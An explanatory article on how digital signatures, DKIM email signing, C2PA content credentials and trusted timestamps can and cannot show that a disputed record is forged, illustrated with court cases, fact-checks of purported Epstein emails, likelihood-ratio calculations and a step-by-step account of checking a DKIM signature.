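# Can signatures, content credentials and timestamps prove that a digital record was forged?

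## What digital signatures and timestamps show

A digital signature is a value that a person, company or device computes from a digital record with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. Several everyday tools use digital signatures. Mail domains sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Some cameras and editing programs attach content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, in a format that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes. Timestamping services certify that a file existed by a stated time. Someone who says that an email, photo or recording bearing their name is a forgery may try to prove it with any of these tools.

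A Massachusetts lawsuit shows the difficulty such a person faces. In December 2000 Suni Munshani sued two venture capitalists and their companies for $25 million over promises he said they had made. He also sued Terago Communications, a company they had invested in, in federal court for 1.2 million of its shares. The defendants there asked the judge to dismiss the case under the Statute of Frauds, which requires written evidence of certain agreements. Munshani produced an email that he said had come from Terago's president, Hemant Trivedi, and the case went ahead. Trivedi swore that he had never sent it, and Munshani swore that he had not tampered with it.

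Munshani conceded that one of the two affidavits had to be false, and he proposed that the state court appoint a neutral expert. After six months of work, the expert concluded in a 147-page report that the email was "clearly not authentic". The trial judge dismissed Munshani's claim. The state's appeals court upheld that decision in *Munshani v. Signal Lake Venture Fund II, LP* (Mills, 2004), noting that by then Munshani essentially admitted the fabrication.

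Trivedi was telling the truth, but a court cannot assume that everyone who disowns a record is. In a Singapore debt case that Legal Wires describes, the judge found the disputed emails authentic and entered judgment for US$600,000 plus interest. When two sworn statements contradict each other, a judge wants evidence that can be checked without relying on either witness. The Massachusetts opinion mentions no digital signature on the email, but suppose Trivedi had signed his emails.

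### From a fingerprint to a signature

Signing starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A forty-page contract also gives 64 characters. If Trivedi's and Munshani's copies of an email gave the same hash, the copies would be identical.

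However, a hash does not show who computed it. Anyone can compute one, so a forger who rewrites an email can compute a new hash for the new version. Signature schemes link the hash to a signer by adding a pair of keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal rules for these schemes, describes the procedure in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Each signer has a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. The signer's software computes the hash of the message and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The recipient's software computes the hash of the message as it arrived, using the same hash function, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

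A toy version of RSA, one of the three techniques that the standard approves, shows how this works. Suppose Trivedi's public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and his private key is 7. If the hash of his email is 4, his mail program raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient's program raises 16 to the 3rd power, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the email, so the signature is valid. If somebody edits the email on the way and its hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 4, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

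A signature check covers exact bytes and does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A mail gateway that adds a legal notice to the body of a signed message can break the signature, just as a forger can by changing a price. A failed check therefore shows that the message and the signature do not match under this key, but not who caused the mismatch or why.

### Tying a key to a name

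The arithmetic connects an email to a key, but it does not show that the key belongs to Hemant Trivedi, because anybody can generate a key pair and label it with his name. A certificate provides that second connection. It is a signed statement by an authority that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or device. In the example, an authority would check Trivedi's identity papers or his control of a Terago mailbox, then sign a short file that pairs his name with his public key. The certificate's reliability depends on how carefully the authority checked.

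The authority signs with its own key, and that key also needs backing, usually a certificate from a higher authority. The chain continues upwards until it reaches an authority that the checking software already accepts. The software's list of accepted authorities is its trust list. Web browsers, Adobe's PDF software and the European Union each have one (C2PA, 2025). C2PA has set up another for content credentials and one for timestamping services. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority can join if it meets the coalition's published policy.

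Because programs use different lists of trusted signers, one may accept a signature that another reports as coming from an unknown signer. An "unknown signer" label on a photograph means that the signer is not on that program's list, and the photograph may still be genuine.

A certificate can also stop being trustworthy. Suppose a thief takes Trivedi's laptop, with the private key on it, on a Monday, and Trivedi reports the loss on Wednesday. The authority then issues a revocation, a notice that the certificate should no longer be trusted. An email that the thief signed on Tuesday still passes the mathematical check, as does every email that Trivedi signed the month before. A careful recipient wants to reject the thief's email and keep Trivedi's, which requires knowing when each signature was made. The recipient can't rely on the date typed in the email, because the thief controls it. For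 this reason, C2PA recommends storing the certificate's status in the content credential and provides for adding a trusted timestamp, which is evidence from an outside party that a given hash existed no later than a stated time.

### Four claims behind a valid signature

When a program reports that a signature is valid, a reader may take the report to mean any of four things:

1. these bytes are unchanged since signing;
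2. this key signed them;
3. this person chose to sign them;
4. what they say is true.

A valid digital signature is direct evidence that a record's bytes have not changed since signing and that a particular key was used to sign them. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the person chose to sign the record and whether its contents are true.

Official descriptions tend to blur the difference between a key and its owner. NIST's overview page, *Digital Signatures*, promises assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information" and that nobody has modified it since. Read literally, this treats a signature made with a person's key as a signature made by that person. In the full standard, NIST warns that the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret, and that using a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the overall system. So the inference from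 "Trivedi's key signed this" to "Trivedi signed this" is only as strong as the evidence about who could use the key. An assistant may know the password. A company may hold all its staff's keys on one server, or set its mail program to sign every outgoing message automatically. A DKIM signature is even weaker evidence of who sent a message, because the key belongs to the mail domain rather than to an individual sender.

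Content credentials show whether a file's provenance information is well formed and free from tampering, and whether the signer is on a trust list. C2PA, the coalition behind them, writes that they make no judgment about whether that information is "true". Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of evidence about generated images and video, that a valid credential can support a video's chain of custody without establishing that the event it depicts took place. They want reviewers to treat a file's origin, its factual truth, its attribution to a source and the authorisation for its use as separate questions, each with its own evidence.

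In the Munshani case, Munshani's paper affidavit about the email was authentic but false. It was authentic because he made it intentionally and nobody altered it afterwards. If he had signed it digitally, the signature would have passed every check.

### Four kinds of forgery dispute

People who call a record forged may mean quite different things, and a signature or timestamp is far more useful for checking some of these claims than others.

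The simplest accusation is that somebody made up the entire record. This happened with the email in Trivedi's name, which Trivedi neither wrote nor sent. *Stupid plaintiff tricks*, from the law firm Constangy, describes another case, in North Carolina. A social worker whose former employer accused her of stealing gift cards produced an email, dated March 27, 2020, in which her supervisor seemed to authorise handing them out. The supervisor denied sending it, and a search of the mail server did not find it. The email also carried an anniversary logo that the employer did not start using until August of that year. The claim about the key is the weak point of an invented record, because a forger without the supposed author's private key cannot produce that author's signature.

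Other disputes concern a genuine record that somebody altered. The forgery is harder to see because most of the text is real, and the named person may have to admit writing nearly all of it. In the recent English case *Amar Lodhia v Twelve Trees (Bromley-By-Bow) Management Company Limited & Ors*, Linden (2026) found that a litigant had both doctored a court order and fabricated letters of claim. If the original carried a signature over the whole text, an altered copy fails the check for unchanged bytes, but the check can't be run if the signature is missing from the copy.

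An English divorce case from October 2025 involved both kinds. The husband relied on three emails to show that his wife had known of large sums he took from their accounts. JMW's *Loh v Loh-Gronager*, a law firm's account of the case, quotes the judge's findings that two had been altered to look as if the wife had been blind-copied and that the third was "entirely concocted". The husband had produced only PDF copies. According to Financial Remedies Journal's *Wei-Lyn Loh v Ardal Loh-Gronager [2025] EWFC 483*, metadata showed that the PDFs were modified minutes after they were created, and the husband had apparently deleted the emails themselves during the proceedings. JMW reports that both sides' experts agreed the metadata was consistent with a change to the text but did not prove one. The judge decided on the balance of probabilities, drawing also on other evidence. Only one of nearly 1,400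 documents referred to an arrangement for the husband to receive £2 million, and his psychotherapist's notes did not mention the advice to delete emails that he blamed for the loss of the originals.

Sometimes only a record's date is disputed. The supposed author may stand by every word, while the other side says the record did not exist at the time claimed. Feinerman (2017), in *Flextronics International USA, Inc. v. SDS-IC Ltd et al*, considered such an email in a federal court in Illinois. Flextronics made plastic pods for a drinks company. When the two companies fell out in March 2015, the drinks company's chief executive, Tomas Schwab, forwarded what looked like an email of November 24, 2014, in which he had returned their contract with amendments. If genuine, it would have shown that the drinks company objected to the terms months before the dispute. Flextronics could not find the email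 on its servers, and the other side could produce it only as text inside the later message.

Daniel Roffman, the expert for Flextronics, checked the email against the software Schwab had at the time. The email was created with a version of Outlook that was not available to Schwab until 2015. Its text was in Calibri, the font used on Schwab's 2015 laptop, while emails from the old laptop used Tahoma. Roffman concluded that somebody had fabricated the email in 2015. An opposing expert called Schwab's account "generally plausible", but only by assuming that Schwab had misremembered several steps. As a sanction, the judge dismissed a counterclaim of more than $280 million. A signature from Schwab would not have settled this dispute, because the date in a signed message is only the signer's claim, and Schwab could have signed a backdated email with his own key. A trusted timestamp from November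 2014 would have been strong evidence for Schwab.

In the remaining kind of dispute, the record carries a valid signature, but the named person says that someone else used the key. The checks give the same results as for a genuine record, because the bytes are unchanged and the right key signed them. The parties then argue about whether that person chose to sign, using evidence about passwords, devices, access to servers and the time of any revocation.

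One dispute can involve several of these complaints. The email in the Flextronics case was both fabricated and backdated, and a thief who signs with a stolen key may also enter a date before the theft.

### Built to confirm, needed to disprove

Digital signatures were designed for a different kind of dispute from Trivedi's. NIST explains that the recipient of signed data can use the signature to demonstrate to a third party that the claimed signer generated it. The standard calls this non-repudiation, because the signer cannot easily disown the signature later. This protects a recipient who holds a genuine record if the sender comes to regret it. Content credentials and timestamps also help people support genuine records. A photographer can use credentials to show where a picture came from, and an inventor can use a timestamp to show that a drawing existed by a certain day.

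An accused person needs to show that a record is not theirs. Trivedi, for example, had to prove that he had not sent an email. If he had signed some of his messages, anyone could have confirmed that those came from his key. The email that Munshani produced would have lacked a signature, but so would any genuine email that Trivedi had sent without signing it.

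## Four ways to show that a record is false

A missing signature is one of four kinds of evidence that an accused person can use, and it is usually the weakest. From strongest to weakest in ordinary cases, they are:

1. a genuine original, or another party's copy, that contradicts the record;
2. something in the record that was impossible at its stated date;
3. a trace of the fabrication, such as an AI image generator's content credential;
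4. an absence, where the record lacks a signature that a genuine one would have, or is missing from a collection that would contain a genuine one.

All four ways can be compared by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the record is forged than if it is genuine. If a flaw appears in 90 of every 100 forgeries and in one of every 100 genuine records, its likelihood ratio is 90, and a judge who began with even odds should now put the odds of forgery at 90 to 1. A finding is strong evidence when it almost never occurs in genuine records. Genuine records seldom contradict their own originals or mention things that did not exist at their stated date, but they often lack signatures, so a missing signature is weaker evidence of forgery.

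### An original that contradicts the record

In 2018 a picture circulated of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up a sheet with a bullseye on it. Someone then made a version in which she tore up the US Constitution, and it went viral. Many people believed the fakes, but *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) gives three reasons why the damage was limited. The genuine image was already circulating widely and available at its source, so checking was quick; journalists were following the Parkland students closely; and the fakes were poor.

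Comparing the two pictures also showed exactly what the forger had changed. But a comparison alone shows only that two versions differ, and each side can accuse the other of the alteration. If Trivedi's copy of an email had offered Munshani 1% of a company and Munshani's copy 10%, the judge would have needed a reason to prefer one of them. A good reason would be a matching copy from somebody with no stake in the dispute, or a valid signature on only one version. This is the best use of a signature for an accused person, because it authenticates the genuine record, which everyone can then compare with the false one.

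A wholly invented record has no original, so Trivedi had nothing of this kind to produce.

### Something impossible at the stated date

On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department published more than 3 million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in August 2019. Two days later, a post on X shared a screenshot of what looked like one of his emails, dated June 22, 2013, that attributed a racist remark to Donald Trump. In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) noticed that the email referred to the domain jeevacation.com. In registration records, the domain's creation date was December 30, 2019, more than six years after the email's date and four months after Epstein's death.

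The anniversary logo in the North Carolina case and the version of Outlook in the Flextronics case were clues of the same kind. Such a detail gives the earliest date at which somebody could have made the record in its present form. (A trusted timestamp gives the latest.)

The clue is weaker if the later detail could have an innocent explanation. Registration records usually give the start of the current registration, so a domain that lapsed and was then registered by a new owner can look younger than it is. An old message can also pick up a new font or logo when a later program displays or forwards it. According to CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?*, nearly all the emails in the release come from one account, jeevacation@gmail.com. The domain in the Epstein screenshot may therefore be a garbled version of a real address, so nobody would have needed to register it. But a garbled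 address would still count against the email, because mail programs copy addresses automatically, while a person typing up a fake can easily get one wrong.

A clue like this can only count against a record. Careful forgers avoid such slips, so a record without one may still be false.

### A trace of the fabrication

Some AI generators attach a content credential that identifies the generator. If a picture that supposedly came straight from a reporter's camera carries one with a valid signature, the main remaining question is whether the generator made the whole picture or retouched a genuine one.

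Forgers can avoid leaving this trace, and it can also be lost by accident. Jia and colleagues point out that a credential may disappear when somebody takes a screenshot of a picture or converts the file. A watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, carries less information but may survive and lead to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

Watermark detectors can also report marks that are not there. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested four variants of TrustMark, an image watermark whose own detectors look for any valid mark. Given four chances per image, these detectors reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. This happens because the detector corrects damaged bits until they form a valid code, and random bits can sometimes be "corrected" into a valid code too. Even if every fake carried the mark and the detector never missed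 one, those error rates would limit the likelihood ratio to between about 7 and 17. A stricter test, which required at least 74 of 100 bits to match one expected code, found no match on any unmarked image. Purely random bits would pass it less than once in a million tries. An editor who hears that software "found a watermark" should therefore ask whether it looked for any valid mark or for one expected code.

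Other traces vary just as much in their strength as evidence. The PDF metadata in the *Loh* divorce case was weak evidence because people often resave genuine PDFs. There was better evidence against a second supposed Epstein email, which linked him to the invention of Bitcoin. MEAWW's *Fact Check* (2026) found that one of the email's two recipient lines repeated the subject line, and that the X account claiming responsibility for the post described itself as satire.

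### A missing signature

Suppose that someone disowns an unsigned email, and that the genuine emails from the same sender usually carry signatures. Two numbers determine how much the missing signature matters. Coverage, or *c*, is the share of the sender's genuine records that carry a signature which can still be checked. The second number, *f*, is the share of forgeries that carry a valid signature. A forgery then lacks a signature with probability 1 − *f*, and a genuine record with probability 1 − *c*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a missing signature:

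likelihood ratio = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *c*)

Multiplying the starting odds of forgery by this ratio gives the new odds. If the starting odds are even, the probability of forgery is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

Counting emails gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 genuine emails and 100 forgeries, and no forger can produce a valid signature (*f* is zero), so all the forgeries are unsigned. If coverage is 20%, 80 of the genuine emails are unsigned too, and 100 of the 180 unsigned emails, or 56%, are forgeries. If coverage is two thirds, only 33 genuine emails are unsigned, and the probability that an unsigned email is forged is 75%. At 99% coverage, only one genuine email is unsigned, and the probability is 99%.

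The table gives the probability that an unsigned record is a forgery, starting from even odds.

| Coverage (*c*) | No forgeries signed (*f* = 0) | 20% of forgeries signed | 50% of forgeries signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| Two thirds | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Most of the gain comes when coverage is already high. Raising coverage from 20% to two thirds raises the likelihood ratio from 1.25 to 3, and raising it from two thirds to 99% raises the ratio to 100. Even odds of forgery are only an assumption. If the probability of forgery based on the other evidence is 10%, a missing signature raises it to 12%, 25% or 92% at the three levels of coverage.

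As *f* rises, a missing signature becomes weaker evidence of forgery. It is no evidence at all when forgeries carry valid signatures as often as genuine records do, and if forgeries carry them more often, a missing signature suggests that the record is genuine. At high coverage, however, a missing signature is still evidence of forgery even when many forgeries carry valid signatures, as the bottom row of the table shows.

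The greater damage is to signed records. The likelihood ratio of a valid signature is *f*, the share of forgeries that carry one, divided by coverage, *c*. While *f* is zero, a valid signature rules out forgery. If *f* is a tenth, coverage is two thirds and the prior odds are even, a signed record has a 13% chance of being false. Key compromise raises *f*, as does accepting credentials without checking what the signer verified. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-generated images with valid credentials asserting human authorship.

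The value of *c* has to be specific to this sender and this kind of copy. A company may sign all email from its office mail server but none that its staff send through an outside newsletter service. A screenshot or printout of an email cannot carry a checkable email signature, so coverage for screenshots is zero, even if the sender signs every email. The likelihood ratio is then 1, which means the missing signature is not evidence for or against forgery. This applies to the Epstein screenshot. Jia and colleagues similarly write that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved.

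People's habits can also distort the figure. Someone who signs routine business mail may choose an unsigned channel for a message they might later want to disown, so coverage for such messages would be far below average.

An investigator can estimate coverage by checking undisputed emails from the same account and period, exported in the same way as the disputed one, and counting how many still pass. The sample needs to be large. If 30 emails are checked and all pass, true coverage could still be as low as about 90% at the 95% confidence level, which supports a likelihood ratio of only about 10. Supporting coverage of 99% and a ratio of 100 takes about 300 passes without a failure.

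### Missing from a collection

The same formula applies to a record that is missing from an archive. Here, coverage is the share of genuine records that a search of the archive would find, and *f* is the share of forgeries it would find.

Malashenko searched the Justice Department's online Epstein library for the words of the supposed email and found no match. A search for the insult alone produced one file, which Epstein did not write and which did not mention Trump. A search for the email's subject line, "NYC Plans", produced only results from 2017.

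The value of these failed searches depends on the claim being tested. The post on X presented the screenshot as part of the department's release, so to test that claim, the library only has to contain what the department published. But the department had already removed thousands of pages to protect victims. *The DOJ Has Been Taking Down Epstein Files. Here's What Remains*, an analysis for CBS News by Ramos, Ingram and Johnston, counted about 65,500 missing pages by late February, about 2.4% of the 2.7 million it found in the main January release. If removals were the only gap, the library would cover 97.6% of the release, and the failed search would raise the probability of forgery from 50% to 98%.

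However, Ramos and colleagues also found that the library's search engine gave inconsistent results, and that some pages had only one letter per line, so a keyword search would probably miss them. If searches miss one in ten of the pages still online, coverage drops to 88% and the probability to 89%.

The library is much weaker evidence on whether Epstein ever wrote such an email. According to Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, the Department of Justice reviewed 6 million pages. The department put its total release at nearly 3.5 million, or 58% of that (Department of Justice, 2026). If a genuine email had the same chance of publication as any other page, its absence would raise a 50% probability of forgery only to 71%. The true figure could be higher, because the department says that some of what it held back was duplicate or unrelated material. It could also be lower, because investigators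 may never have obtained the email. CBS News reported in June that emails from Epstein's earlier accounts were missing. Its October article, *Classified material missing from Epstein files, documents suggest*, reported that missing pages contradicted the department's claims about the files.

The formula also shows how complete an archive must be. If no forgery can get into it, a record's absence raises the probability of forgery from 50% to 95% when the archive holds about 95% of genuine records, and to 99% when it holds 99%. If the probability starts at 10%, reaching 95% requires the archive to hold 99.4%. Few collections can show that they are so complete. Serial numbers help because outsiders can see the gaps. Ramos and colleagues report that the numbers stamped on the Epstein documents indicate that records are missing from an interview with a woman who accused Trump of sexual assault,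 an accusation he denies. Some public logs also let anyone prove that an entry is absent.

Malashenko rightly gives the domain's registration date more weight than the failed searches. The email could in principle have been among the removed pages, but Malashenko considers this unlikely because of that date.

Finding the email in the library would not have proved it genuine either, because the department included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI. The department warned that the release may contain fake documents, images and videos.

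### The liar's dividend

A guilty person can cast doubt on a genuine record in the same way that an innocent person casts doubt on a forged one. Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend, because liars can more easily escape accountability for what they really said or did once people know that convincing fakes exist. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's past remarks on the safety of self-driving cars should stay out of court because they could be deepfakes. It also cites Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called tapes of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered" although experts had confirmed them.

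Wider use of signatures could make such denials harder or easier. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the effect for political recordings. If 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and 90% of the 700 genuine ones carry content credentials, 70 genuine recordings have no credentials. An AI detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and catches 90% of fakes would pass about 66 of those 70, along with 30 fakes. A recording that has no credentials but passes the detector therefore has a 69% probability of being genuine, compared with 96% if nobody used credentials.

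Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as the remaining doubt about a genuine unsigned recording. In this example, it grows from 4% to 31% as coverage rises from zero to 90%. The doubt disappears for signed recordings because, in the model, nobody can forge a credential. The images made by Nemecek and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption. The average credibility of all genuine recordings that pass the detector rises from 96% to 97%.

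The paper welcomes the pressure this puts on campaigns to sign whatever they want people to believe. But that pressure also casts doubt on genuine recordings whose makers could not sign them or whose credentials were lost. A bystander's phone may not support credentials, and the paper notes that WhatsApp strips metadata by default. A politician caught on such a recording could more plausibly call it fake if most recordings carried credentials than if none did.

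The paper raises the main objection to its own argument, which is that voters mostly do not update their beliefs in this way. Research on fake news has found that it mainly reaches people who already agree with it and persuades few others. The paper argues that the dividend would still exist, because a denial gives supporters an excuse to disbelieve a genuine recording.

Research on warning labels gives further reason to doubt that people interpret a missing mark correctly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect, in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning, even after someone explains the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made participants more receptive to false claims that came with human-made pictures.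 A missing warning differs from a missing signature, but to interpret either one, readers have to know how often the mark would normally appear.

Experiments have measured the dividend directly, with mixed results. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about a politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the story was in text, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

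Video was much harder to deny, with only one of four comparisons showing a significant gain. The results on belief were also less consistent than those on support. In the fifth experiment, the share who believed that the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to about 35%, but the earlier experiments that compared a false claim with silence asked a vaguer question and found no significant drop. Claims of "misinformation" also did not work significantly better than a plain denial. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary lying and have little to do with deepfakes.

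Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians benefited from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

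Comparing the lie with an apology probably exaggerates its effect, because only the apology confirms the drunkenness. Only about a sixth of the gain came from participants believing the video was fake. The sample was also small and mostly students. Neither team varied whether the recording carried a signature, so their results do not test the predicted link between coverage and deniability.

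## Checking a disputed email

An accused person is most likely to find a signature on an email, because many mail servers automatically sign every outgoing message. They use DKIM, which did not exist when Munshani produced his email. If the same dispute arose today, an examiner could test the email in minutes. The signature might pass or fail, the email might have no signature, or the key needed for the check might be gone.

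### Getting the original message

An email has a body, which holds the text and any attachments, and a header. The header lists the sender, recipient, date and subject, along with many lines that mail programs hide, such as a log of the servers that handled the message. The DKIM signature is one of the hidden lines, so a printout, PDF or screenshot leaves it out. Ordinary forwarding also removes it. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, points out in a guide to checking emails that nobody could use DKIM to check the emails Donald Trump Jr. tweeted, though he had more or less authenticated them by tweeting them.

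The examiner therefore needs the raw message, which is the complete file as the mail system stores it. Gmail users can download it through the "Show Original" command and send it as an attachment. An examiner could not have gone further in two of the disputes described earlier, because Schwab's side could produce his email only as text inside a later message and the husband in the *Loh* divorce had only PDFs.

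It also matters whose mailbox the copy comes from. *KeyForge* (2019), a paper on stolen email, explains that the signature is added by the server that accepts outgoing mail, not by the sender's own program. The copy in the sender's Sent folder normally has no such signature, so its absence there is no sign of forgery. If someone like Trivedi wants to show that he sent a different version of an email, the signed copy is in somebody else's mailbox, and the best person to ask is a recipient with no stake in the dispute.

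### Running the check

Gungor, in *Leveraging DKIM In Email Forensics*, works through the check by hand on a message sent from Gmail. Gungor is a forensic examiner whom courts have appointed as a neutral expert, the role that decided the Munshani case. The signature line in the header consists of short labelled tags, of which these matter most:

| Tag | Value in the Gmail example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
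| d | gmail.com | The domain that signed |
| s | 20161025 | The selector, a label for one of the domain's keys |
| h | Mime-Version, From, Date, Message-ID, Subject, To | The header lines that the signature covers |
| c | relaxed/relaxed | How much reformatting the check tolerates |
| bh | A 44-character code | The hash of the body |
| b | A longer code | The signature itself |

With the raw message in hand, the examiner's software does three things:

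1. It fetches the public key. Domains publish their DKIM keys in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, and the d and s tags together give the entry to look up.
2. It recomputes the hash of the body and compares the result with the bh tag. (DKIM writes a SHA-256 hash in a more compact alphabet, so it takes 44 characters here instead of 64.)
3. It gathers the header lines named in the h tag, adds the signature line without the signature value, and computes a hash of them all. The public key then shows whether the signature fits that hash.

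The signature line contains the body's hash, so a single signature protects both parts of the message. If a recipient changes "1%" to "10%" in the body of an email from Trivedi, the body no longer matches the hash in the bh tag. If the recipient also replaces that hash, the header changes and no longer matches the signature.

The check allows some reformatting under the "relaxed" rules, which treat several spaces as one and ignore blank lines at the end of the body. Under the "simple" rules, almost any change causes a failure. Free programs such as dkimpy, which ProPublica recommends, run the whole procedure. But Gungor warns that most of the tools he has come across do not implement every detail of the standard, so an examiner should be able to repeat an important check by hand.

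### What the signature covers

The signature covers the body, including attachments, but only those header lines listed in the h tag. The standard requires the From line to be listed, and the Gmail example also lists the date, subject and recipient. A domain can use an optional length tag, l, to limit the signature to the first part of the body. Text added after that point would not cause a failure, so an examiner who finds this tag has to treat the rest of the body as unsigned.

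The date is only the sender's claim, even when the signature covers it. The server signs the date as it stands, so an employee whose computer clock is wrong will send a validly signed email with the wrong date. Mail systems normally remove the list of blind-copied recipients before delivery, so a DKIM signature could not have settled whether the wife in *Loh* had received the emails as blind copies.

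The largest limitation is that a valid signature doesn't identify the person who sent the email. The key in Gungor's example belongs to gmail.com, which uses it to sign mail for everyone on Gmail. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which publishes the technical standards for email, notes that these checks validate the use of a domain and not the part of the address before the @ sign. A valid signature on an email from Trivedi's address at terago.example, an invented domain, would show that Terago's mail system had handled it, but not that Trivedi had sent it. A colleague could produce the same signature if the company's server let staff send mail under each other's names.

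### What each result means for someone who denies the email

A valid signature makes it harder to claim that the accuser invented the whole email. If Munshani's copy had carried one from Terago's domain, Trivedi could hardly have claimed that Munshani simply typed the email himself. He would have had to argue that someone else had used his account, Terago's server or the signing key.

Passing a signature check can also help the accused, most clearly when it authenticates the original of an altered email. A valid signature may also be for the wrong domain. For example, an email from "terrago.example" can pass every check for that domain, but the extra letter shows that it did not come from Terago.

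A failed check needs an explanation before anyone can draw a conclusion from it. Gungor advises finding out whether the body hash or the header hash didn't match, or the public key was missing. Even a genuine mismatch proves little by itself. ProPublica tells reporters that after a failed check they don't know whether anyone tampered with the email. As with a missing signature, it helps to compare the email with undisputed ones from the same sender and mailbox. If half of those also fail, the likelihood ratio of a failure cannot exceed 2. If hundreds pass and only the disputed email has a mismatched body, the failure is strong evidence that something happened to that message in particular.

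If the email has no signature, how much that matters depends on how consistently the sender's emails were signed. Gungor makes the same point about a forger who removes the signature from an altered message. This is simple to do, but an examiner can notice it fairly easily by comparing the message with others from the same sender and period, provided those are signed.

Sometimes a message has a DKIM signature, but the domain no longer publishes the key needed to check it. Domains replace their keys, and DKIM was meant for checking messages on arrival, not years later. Some programs report a missing key as a failure, but the signature hasn't been tested, so the result is not evidence for or against the accused. An archive of old keys may still make the check possible. A lookup can also fail because of a temporary DNS fault, in which case the examiner should try again later.

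When the key is gone, the header may still contain a record of an earlier check. Gmail and other receiving services add a line called Authentication-Results, which records whether DKIM passed when the message arrived. In Gungor's example, the line also includes the first characters of the signature, which can help an examiner work out when somebody changed the message. But the line is ordinary text in a file that the recipient controls, so an accused person can fairly object that the recipient could have invented it along with the email.

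### Why genuine emails fail

DKIM failures are common because email often changes on its way to the reader. According to Adams and Levine (2026) in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, the usual causes are mailing lists that add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body, and forwarding systems that convert the text to a different encoding. Each of these changes can break the original signature, though none is dishonest. *KeyForge* notes that a failure caused by a faulty set-up looks the same as one caused by attempted forgery.

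Mailing lists can also make genuine mail look suspicious by rewriting the From line. List software started doing this after large mail providers began asking receivers to reject unauthenticated messages. According to the IETF, some lists substitute their own address, and others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. An investigator who has never seen this could easily mistake the rewritten address for a clumsy fake.

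An email can also be damaged after delivery. Exporting a mailbox to another format may rebuild each message instead of copying it, and the rebuilt version may not match the original byte for byte. Such damage is visible in the emails that the Justice Department released from its Epstein investigation. Dzieza (2026), in *Why are Epstein's emails full of equals signs?*, traced their stray symbols to what was probably a technical error. Email uses the equals sign to encode line breaks and special characters, and a faulty conversion can leave the code in the text. A message in that state would fail a DKIM check even if every word were genuine.

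*A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment*, which drew on 460 million signatures from real emails, found that 2.9% of the popular domains with DKIM had misconfigured it.

### What DMARC and ARC add

A valid DKIM signature can come from any domain. A newsletter company might sign a message with its own key while the From line shows a client's address, and a fraudster could do the same. DMARC addresses this by comparing the signing domain with the domain in the From line. A domain publishes a DMARC policy to tell receivers what to do with mail that uses its name but fails authentication. The current version dates from May 20, 2026, when DMARC also moved onto the IETF's formal standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

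*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) requires a message to pass either DKIM or SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a system in which a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. The domain that passed must also be "aligned" with the one in the From line. Nearly all domains use relaxed alignment, under which mail.terago.example matches terago.example. Strict alignment requires the two names to be identical.

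A "dmarc=pass" result in an email header is weaker evidence than it appears, because SPF alone can produce it. SPF checks the server that delivered the message and offers little assurance about the message's contents. If the pass relied only on SPF, the recipient could have edited the text afterwards, and no signature would reveal the change. An examiner should therefore look for an aligned DKIM signature and verify it directly.

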